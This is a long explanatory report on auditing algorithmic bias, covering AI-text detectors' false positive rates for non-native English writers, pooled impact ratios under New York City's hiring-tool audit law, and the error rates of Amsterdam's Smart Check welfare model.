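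Even for 2023, the gap of 56 percentage points can't be attributed to language alone. The TOEFL candidates were probably older than the eighth-graders, and they were writing for a language test with different questions. People may also post their better essays on a forum, or correct them first, whereas a scoring dataset needs both weak and good essays. The American children's spelling mistakes could have raised their essays' perplexity, making detectors less likely to flag them. The team also didn't establish each American child's first language.

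Length is another possible confounder. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum.

An auditor cannot adjust for these differences using the essays Liang and colleagues used, because every non-native essay came from one source and every native essay from another. The parliamentary portraits had a similar problem, but the South African portraits included both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women.

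Al Ali and colleagues found that an invisible character can create a gap in false positive rates between groups of writers. Their AI-text detector for Czech wrongly flagged 47.6% of essays by non-native speakers and 28.4% of essays by native schoolchildren. The children's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but have a different code. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, leaving the words unchanged, the children's false positive rate rose to 57.6%. The non-native speakers' rate had been 19 points higher than the children's and was now 10 points lower.

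Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 papers on detection and found that researchers often used whatever human texts were available, without controlling the task or the conditions of writing.

### Rewriting the essays

Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite both sets of essays. When they asked it to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American children's essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

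This is good evidence that wording affected the detectors, because each essay kept its author and topic. It also makes the proposed mechanism more plausible, since perplexity rose for the TOEFL essays and fell for the children's essays. But ChatGPT may have corrected the children's spelling while simplifying their vocabulary, and corrected spelling alone would make a text more predictable. The simplified essays were also partly machine-written, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake. That objection doesn't apply to the TOEFL essays, which the detectors flagged less often after ChatGPT edited them.

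The experiment does not show how much a writer's first language affects the detectors' results. To measure that, the team would have needed essays by native speakers of similar age answering the same questions. If those writers also used plain words under time pressure, the detectors might have flagged many of their essays too.

The team made one comparison within a single genre, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. Abstracts from authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the rest (p = 0.035), but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Country is also a rough guide to first language. Du and Koga (2025) raised that objection in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* against a later study that treated authors at US institutions as native speakers.

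Human editing affects detector results differently from ChatGPT's rewriting. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. Among the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities, flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged fewer of the edited versions (7.6%) than of the originals (16.7%), although another table in the paper gives a larger drop of 13 points.

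A likely explanation is that the editors mainly removed errors, which makes a text more predictable, while ChatGPT was instructed to enrich the vocabulary. Making a text sound more like a native speaker's can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on what changes and which detector is used. The study has no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

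### When both groups take the same test

A 2024 study by Yang Jiang and three colleagues compared native and non-native writers within one test, the GRE, which US graduate schools use for admissions. They worked at ETS, which runs both the GRE and the TOEFL. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) summarise the design in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*. Fauss and Li worked on both studies.

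The team used 10,000 essays by test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 GRE writing tasks. They trained their own detectors on perplexity, calculated with the older model GPT-2, and on linguistic features from e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program. The best detector classified nearly 100% of a held-out set correctly, and the team found no evidence that it was biased against non-native speakers.

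Using essays from the same test removes several of the differences in the 2023 study, including the task and where researchers collected the essays. But the detectors also changed, which could explain the whole difference in findings. Jiang's were trained on thousands of human-written GRE essays, while the seven products from 2023 were for general use. A detector that makes almost no errors can also show almost no gap in errors between groups, just as the police face-matching software showed no gap in false matches at its strictest threshold.

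Both studies involved perplexity, and most of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested also used GPT-2. So a detector can use perplexity without producing a measurable gap, at least when it also uses other features and has been trained on relevant examples.

Zu and colleagues provide further evidence that training matters. They built eight detectors for a standardised test of English proficiency, whose candidates are presumably mostly non-native speakers. Candidates had 10 minutes to write a short essay. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 4.1% of 1,000 human essays, compared with 61% of the TOEFL essays in 2023.

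To separate the two explanations fully, researchers would have to run both kinds of detector on both sets of essays. Others have already done part of this by running newer detectors on the 2023 essays.

### Detectors in use in 2025 and 2026

Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, on those essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. In November 2026, GPTZero reported that version 5.0 of its detector had flagged none from either set. The improvement must come from the detectors, as it did when the gender classifiers were retested on the same portraits. However, a company could have tuned its product to these essays, since they are public.

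The next table gives false positive rates from these and other tests. The figures for Pangram and Turnitin are the companies' own, as quoted by GPTZero, and the Turnitin figures are from October 2023.

| Detector | Tested by | Texts | Non-native writers or English learners | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plagramme | Al Ali and colleagues | The 2023 essay sets | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme | Al Ali and colleagues | Czech essays | 2.0% | 1.0% |
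| GPTZero 5.0 | Its maker | The 2023 essay sets | 0 of 91 | 0 of 88 |
| GPTZero 5.0 | Its maker | US school essays | 0 of 914 | 0 of 8,984 |
| Pangram | Its maker | Three collections, 300+ words | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Turnitin | Its maker | Three collections, 300+ words | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The Czech result suggests the problem varies by language. Non-native essays had higher perplexity than native ones, perhaps because Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong. But the test used at most 100 essays per group, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The native writers were children, and the researchers had picked Plagramme because it did well on their documents.

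It is also unclear why Plagramme still flagged so many TOEFL essays. Its scores on the 2023 essays had almost no correlation with predictability, so Al Ali and colleagues suspected another cause. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) disputes their broader conclusion and argues that trained detectors still largely measure how typical a text is.

The makers' results are encouraging but incomplete. Zero flags among 914 English learners is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 0.3%, which is still very low. A school also needs to know how many machine-written essays the detector catches at the same threshold. The 300-word minimum excludes the short texts for which Turnitin had found a difference.

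In the largest independent test, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. The detectors were public research models, not the main commercial products. The paper reports average scores by group rather than false positive rates. English learners had higher average scores than other pupils on 12 of the detectors, but on nine of those the difference was below 0.05.

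The three larger differences, from 0.135 to 0.18, came from detectors that scored only 0.26 to 0.67 in a separate accuracy test, where guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate detector, Desklib, scored 0.99 in that test, and its average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.001. A school that chooses an inaccurate detector may therefore get a large difference between the groups as well as many errors.

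The groups in this study, too, come partly from different sources. Before the researchers removed duplicates, about half of the English learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners only. The researchers also used regression to adjust for length and perplexity. Adjusting for length makes sense, but perplexity may mediate the effect of language background on score, like photo quality in the passport booth example.

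The choice of detector can matter more than any of these group differences. Park and colleagues ran public detectors on the same manuscripts, all written by non-native speakers before ChatGPT's release, and measured false positive rates from 0.0% (Binoculars) to 100% (Log-rank). They used each detector as supplied, without adjusting it to academic writing.

### What students hand in

Coursework differs from all these essay sets because students choose among topics, write over several days, quote sources and get help from friends or tutors. Hao considers detection more manageable in supervised tests, where the tasks are fixed and authentic human answers are plentiful, than in open settings.

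Students also mix their own writing with AI-generated text. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that half of the work assessed by Turnitin's tools showed some evidence of AI writing. That figure comes from a detector, so it includes any false positives. Hao knows of no generally applicable method that reliably identifies mixed texts.

Texts written by a person and edited with AI can create a gap between language groups even if a detector treats everyone's writing alike. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of letters to a medical journal after an AI tool had polished them, regardless of the writers' language background. If non-native students use such tools more often to correct their English, detectors will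 flag their work more often. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the school allows AI proofreading.

The AI tool used to edit a text also affects the detector's score. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that GPTZero gave human abstracts an average AI probability of 55.5% after Google's Gemini had improved them, but 19.8% after ChatGPT had. These results come from an earlier version of GPTZero than the one in the table.

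There is little evidence from actual use. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor who noticed that Turnitin flagged international students' papers much more often. In two cases, he had good reason to think the students had done the work themselves. His observations justify investigating further, but a few papers from one instructor's classes aren't enough to estimate a rate. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Washington State University checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated that almost 1,500 had been wrongly flagged. The university calculated this by assuming a false positive rate of 1%, so the estimate can't show whether the rate differs between groups.

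### A test for one school

A school could test its own detector for bias by running it, at the threshold the school uses, on work that its students certainly wrote. Coursework from before ChatGPT would be the best place to start, because native and non-native English speakers had answered the same assignments in the same courses. The school would need each student's first language from its records, since nationality is a poor substitute. It could then compare the two groups' false positive rates across all the essays, and again among essays of similar length on the same assignment. The overall comparison would estimate the deployment gap for entirely human work, and the school could use the narrower ones to calculate an adjusted gap.

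Old coursework is an imperfect test set because today's students may write differently, and a company that stores submitted papers may have trained its detector on them. New essays written under supervision avoid both problems, but they are shorter and less polished than coursework, so the school should test both kinds. It should report results for AI-polished work separately, according to its own rules on what students may use.

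The smaller the gap a school wants to detect, the more essays it needs. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 essays from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A small college could not collect that many, but a few dozen from each group would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in 2023.

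## Hiring tools and the records used to audit them

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law applies when an employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or classification, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules for these audits and has enforced them since July 2023.

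### The impact ratio

The required audit compares the tool's decisions instead of its errors, so the auditor doesn't need to know who would have been good at the job. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

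In an example from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, and dividing the rate for Black applicants by it gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may keep using a tool whatever its ratios, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

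An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for leaving it out. In the city's example, the only combination with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90, which is a good reason for the exemption. But the exemption also lets auditors leave the smallest groups out of the published ratios every year.

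Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide whom to interview. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose half of group A and half of group B score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If A's better candidates are all slightly above the median and B's are far above it, an employer that interviews the top tenth will interview only people from group B. The company Holistic AI warned, in a public comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that this metric could be misleading when the scores have two separate peaks.

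The impact ratio also doesn't account for how the pool of applicants was formed. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, point out that an employer who accepts 50 of 100 men and 1 of 2 women gets a perfect ratio of 1.0. They also imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply, so selection happens before the tool screens anyone. If the company accepts equal shares of both sexes, the ratio is again 1.0, even though the women had to be better qualified than the men. Two of the three work for Eticas.ai, which makes software for broader audits, but the arithmetic is right.

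### Whose records the auditor may use

The rules generally require historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. This standard is stricter than those in the cases so far, but the exceptions weaken it considerably. The table summarises three situations that DCWP describes.

| Employer's experience with the tool | Its own records alone | Records pooled from several employers | Test data |
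|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Six months, too few records | Not sufficient | Allowed if it adds its own | Allowed |
| Three years, enough records | Allowed | Allowed if it adds its own | Not allowed |

"Test data" means anything other than historical data, including invented applicants. An employer may use it when there are too few historical records for what the rules call a "statistically significant bias audit". The phrase is odd, because statistical significance is a property of a measured difference, not of an audit. DCWP has set no minimum number of records and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has no standards for test data either, though the published summary must include the source of the data and the reason the auditor didn't use historical records.

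An employer with many records of its own may still use a pooled audit if it contributes those records. Its applicants could then be a tiny part of the pooled data. DCWP also confirms that the employers in a pool don't need to have used the tool for the same type of job.

### How pooling can reverse the result

Suppose a warehouse company and a bank use the same vendor's tool. The tool selects 80% of applicants at the warehouse company, which has many vacancies, and 20% at the bank. Within each company, it treats the two groups the same.

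| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Bank | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 0.47 |

The pooled ratio is far below four-fifths because most of group B applied to the bank, where the tool rejects nearly everyone. The employer is a confounder, as photo quality was for the passport checker.

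A pooled result can favour one group even when every result that went into it favours the other. If the tool selected 84% of group B at the warehouse and 24% at the bank, it would favour B at both employers, but its pooled selection rate would be 36% for B and 68% for A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because the difference in where the two groups applied affects the pooled rates more than the difference in how the tool treated them.

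Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose the warehouse and the bank get the same number of applicants, half from A and half from B. The tool selects 40% of A and 60% of B at the warehouse, but 60% of A and 40% of B at the bank. The impact ratio is 0.67 for A at the warehouse and 0.67 for B at the bank. The pooled selection rate is 50% for both groups, so the published ratio would be 1.0.

Standardising the data so that both groups have the same mix of employers brings the adjusted ratio in the table to 1.0, which is correct. But the adjusted ratio would also be 1.0 if the two employers had biases that cancelled out. To detect that, an auditor has to look at each employer separately, and preferably at each job, because one employer may hire both warehouse staff and accountants.

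### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

Real hiring records show biases that disappear when the records are pooled. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used software from the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then used the results to recommend or reject applicants.

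Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratios were 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers then examined each position separately and counted an adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for them at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

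Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the disparities, leaving only architecture and engineering with ratios below 0.8. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, likened the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs.

Analysing positions separately leaves small samples, which make the ratio sensitive to chance. If every person in two groups of 30 has a 50% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one more than a third of the time. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested for significance and corrected for the number of positions they tested. Without the correction, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They could analyse only 772 positions for Black applicants,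 partly because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. New York's rules don't require a significance test for the ratio, so a city that switched to ratios for single positions would also have to add a test.

The vendor, pymetrics, had tried to prevent these disparities by adjusting each model to avoid adverse impact before an employer used it. Outside researchers had confirmed this for seven models in a study that pymetrics funded. One plausible explanation for the disparities is that the people who later applied for a job differed from the people in the data pymetrics had used to check the model. The records can't show whether this happened. They also contain no measure of job performance, so they can't show whether the games predicted anything useful about the rejected applicants.

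Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, the approach US federal guidelines already take for ordinary hiring. They note that this may conflict with the city's guidance, whose worked example uses records from multiple employers.

### Enforcement of the law

Better calculations would help only if employers carry out the audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and many have published nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the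 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the enforcement gaps to employers. By November the agency had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more published ratios, but under the current rules many could still come from pooled records.

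### Applicants who exist only on paper

An auditor can avoid differences between real applicants by using fictitious ones. Social scientists have long tested employers this way, sending out made-up applications and counting the replies. In the largest such experiment in the United States, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for about 7% of the positions.

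The researchers assign the names, or another signal such as age, at random. Qualifications, address and work history then can't differ systematically between the groups, so a difference in replies too large to be chance must come from the signal. Software is easier to test because an auditor can submit the same file twice and change only the name, which a human recruiter would probably notice. The same logic applies to the matched synthetic faces used to test gender classifiers.

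Such a test measures only how the tool responds to the signal that changes. The pymetrics models used data from games, not names, so swapping names would not have affected them, yet their recommendations had an adverse impact on real applicants. A name can also suggest something besides race, such as social class, in which case the result combines the effects of both.

Randomisation also can't make the invented CVs resemble real ones. Suppose a tool selects everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100, and a certain kind of name lowers the score by 4 points. The name changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have scored from 60 up to just under 64. If 2% of real applicants are in that range, the name lowers the selection rate by 2 percentage points. If the researcher has written mostly borderline CVs and 30% are in that range, the measured gap is 30 percentage points. If all the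 CVs are excellent, the measured gap is zero. None of these comparisons is confounded, but only a test with a realistic spread of scores would predict the gap among real applicants.

When a language model screens CVs, the measured bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. In earlier, simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate seemed to remove differences by race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and instructions to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, despite the instructions against bias. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, in both freely available models and commercial ones from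 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In this report's terms, the context was an effect modifier. Demanding only the top 10% changes who counts as borderline, as raising the cut-off does in the example above, but that can't explain any effect of the company descriptions. Karvonen and Marks also found that neutralising the patterns in a model's internal activity that tracked race and sex held up better than prompting, keeping the differences below 2.5% in every setting they tried. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the 12% figure is a poor guide to current screening tools. An auditor who tests a newer model still needs to use the employer's actual prompt.

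### When the employers' decisions are the labels

Results from a field experiment can also be used to train and test a classifier. *The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, uses data from an experiment on age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. Employers invited 19% of applicants aged about 30 to an interview, compared with 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, although the CVs were otherwise comparable.

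Sariola and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, a random forest and a neural network, to predict which applicants would get an invitation. Each classifier then selected the top 16% of a held-out set. A false positive was an applicant whom the classifier selected but no employer had invited. The team subtracted the older applicants' false positive rate from the younger applicants', so a positive gap means the classifier selected uninvited younger applicants at a higher rate than uninvited older ones.

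With no correction, the random forest had a gap of 3.8 points. The researchers then tried a common remedy called equalising base rates. They deleted older applicants without invitations from the training data until both age groups had the same share of invitations. The gap changed to −3.1 points, so the classifier now appeared slightly biased in favour of older people.

But the labels in the test set came from the same employers who had discriminated by age. To correct this, the team used another model to estimate how much being young would change each applicant's chance of an invitation. They then changed some young applicants' invitations to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to invitations, until both groups had equal invitation rates. Measured against these repaired labels, the random forest trained on equalised data had a gap of 4.2 points in favour of the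 young. The neural network's gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the "≈ 10% disparity" in the paper's summary. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and slightly lowered its accuracy.

The X-ray labels had the same problem, but here the team knew how many invitations each group should have received, because the experimenters had made the age groups equally qualified. The team still had to guess which individual labels to change, and the measured gap depends heavily on that guess. The table shows an example from the paper, in which the repair changes 20 labels in each group, and adds another case in the last row.

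| Labels | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 points |
| Repaired, classifier had selected 15 of the 20 in each group | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 5 of 80 (6.3%) | 31 points |
| Repaired, classifier had selected none of them | 30 of 120 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 0 |

The published procedure adds to the doubt because it changes the labels of the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although the stated aim was to find people who had lost an invitation because of their age. This may be a misprint.

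A gap in false positive rates on the repaired labels also doesn't prove that older people would get fewer interviews. A group's selection rate equals

prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate,

and the repair gives both groups the same prevalence. If a classifier selected equal shares of both, a higher false positive rate for the young would have to come with a lower true positive rate. In a randomised dataset the simplest test needs no labels at all. The groups are equally qualified by design, so an auditor can compare the shares that the classifier selects, and the impact ratio is well suited to that.

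The study's evidence that labels can change the direction of a measured bias is stronger than its estimate of the size. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, and the experimenters had made Spanish equally common at every age. To show what happens without that balance, Sariola and colleagues removed CVs until 90% of the younger applicants spoke Spanish and 10% of the older ones did, as might happen in a company's own records. The neural network trained on equalised data then had a gap of −11 points on the employers' labels and +27 points on the repaired ones.

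### Balancing men and women in a test set

An earlier experiment with text classifiers changed only the proportions of men and women in the test data. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Over 90% of the nurses in the collection were women. The researchers tested the model on the original test set and on two balanced versions, which had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. They balanced one version by leaving out some biographies and the other by repeating some.

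For each occupation, the researchers calculated the gap between women and men on several metrics, then correlated each gap with the share of women in that occupation. For true positive rates, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.78 on the original test set to 0.75 on both balanced sets. For precision (one minus the false discovery rate), it went from 0.71 on the original set to −0.80 on the set balanced by repeating biographies and −0.89 on the set balanced by omitting them. An auditor using precision would therefore have concluded that, in mostly female occupations, the model favoured women when tested on the original set and men when tested on either balanced set.

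Such a reversal is possible because precision, unlike the true positive rate, depends on prevalence. Suppose the model correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels as nurses 2% of women and 0.5% of men who are not nurses. If 9% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, the label is right for 82% of the women who receive it and 62% of the men. If 5% of each sex are nurses, it is right for 70% of the women and 89% of the men. In the original mix, the label is right more often for women because the larger share of nurses among them outweighs their higher false positive rate.

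Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring bias in a model. These make sense for finding out what the model has learned, but a test set can be balanced in more than one way. On one of their other measures, which depends partly on how often predictions are right, the bias fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when they balanced the set by repeating biographies and rose to 9.15 when they balanced it by leaving some out. A recruiter who uses such a model to search for nurses will receive biographies in their natural proportions, so the precision gap measured on the original mix is closer to the gap in deployment.

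## Amsterdam's welfare-application model before and during its pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted a classifier called Smart Check on people applying for welfare, after testing it on past investigations and on about a year of earlier applications. In the earlier tests, it wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often than women and Dutch applicants. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the accompanying Pulitzer Center story, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describe each stage.

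Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and an investigation can delay payments that people need. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Amsterdam wanted its Smart Check model to replace the caseworker's first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases. Officials projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

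They also wanted to avoid another scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and then wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

### The model and the city's measure of fairness

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file, and any earlier applications or benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the features so staff can see what raised a score. It marked an application "investigation-worthy" if the score was above 0.56.

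The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had chosen because something looked wrong. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned the judgements of caseworkers who were harsher on some groups. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, points out the related problem that inspectors who concentrate on one group will find more violations there, which distorts the picture of that group.

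To judge fairness, the city compared false positive shares, meaning wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in their group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it considered the false discovery rate too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The false positive share also has a practical advantage, because an auditor needs to know the outcome only for flagged applications. But it depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier:

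false positive share = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

If most people in a group need investigating, the model can wrongly flag only the few who don't. The group can then have a low false positive share even if the model flags a large fraction of those few.

### Three sets of applications

Data protection law prevented the city from giving applicants' records to the journalists. Under the arrangement described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent code and tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned only totals. The journalists received confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by sex, Dutch citizenship or parenthood. These covered the model before and after the city corrected it, on three sets of data:

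- the training and test cases, which came from past investigations;
- the "pre-pilot" applications, which people had submitted between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022;
- the applications in the 2023 pilot, of which there were nearly 1,600.

In the pre-pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on applications it had already handled, and investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged. These checks had no consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

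The next table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, by the city's measure. The last row gives the city's results for its own caseworkers.

| Who or what did the flagging | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, by about as much as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |
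| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city corrected for this by reweighting its training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants labeled "investigation-worthy" and more to those without the label. It did the opposite for Western applicants.

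Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones have the label. Giving each labelled non-Western applicant a weight of 0.83 and each unlabelled one a weight of 1.25 makes the group's labelled share 50%. Swapping the weights for Western applicants makes their share 50% too. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with the label. Nationality isn't one of the 15 features, so the correction works only through features associated with it, such as housing history, and changes the scores of everyone who has those features.

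Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other people, saw that difference grow. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the corrected model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

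The gap in false discovery rates also grew. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier can't have equal false positive, true positive and false discovery rates in both groups, but all three gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the constraint when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another in this situation, and that the wider gap was mathematically guaranteed. In its example for the original model, all three gaps would shrink if the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants fell from 44% to 30% and their true positive rate fell from 59% to 40%. Fewer non-Dutch applicants would be investigated needlessly, though the model would also miss more of the cases that deserved investigation.

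The remote analysis also had weaknesses. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, although they saw no sign of manipulation. When the city reran its work, it could not recreate its original split between training and test cases, and its results for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its own bias report. The city returned separate totals for each characteristic, so the journalists could calculate only unadjusted gaps and could not tell whether Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with similar households had similar error rates. If the journalists' code had calculated an adjusted gap, the city could have returned it without releasing anybody's records.

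### The original model's error rates at a lower prevalence

Lighthouse Reports published four rates for the original model, comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They are enough to calculate each group's true positive rate and prevalence, the share of applicants who needed investigating. Dividing the share of all applicants wrongly flagged by the false positive rate gives the share who did not need investigating. For Dutch applicants that is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, so the prevalence is 47%. The model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, and subtracting the 13.70% wrongly flagged leaves 20.88% flagged correctly. Dividing that by the prevalence gives a true positive rate of 44%. The same steps for non-Dutch applicants give a prevalence of 60% and a true positive rate of 59%.

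The table compares these results with a calculation in which both groups have a prevalence of 7% and the model's true and false positive rates stay the same. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Dutch, original data | Non-Dutch, original data | Dutch, 7% prevalence | Non-Dutch, 7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 47.0 | 59.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| False positive rate | 25.9 | 43.9 | 25.9 | 43.9 |
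| True positive rate | 44.4 | 59.2 | 44.4 | 59.2 |
| Flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| False positive share | 13.7 | 17.7 | 24.0 | 40.8 |
| False discovery rate | 39.6 | 33.3 | 88.6 | 90.8 |

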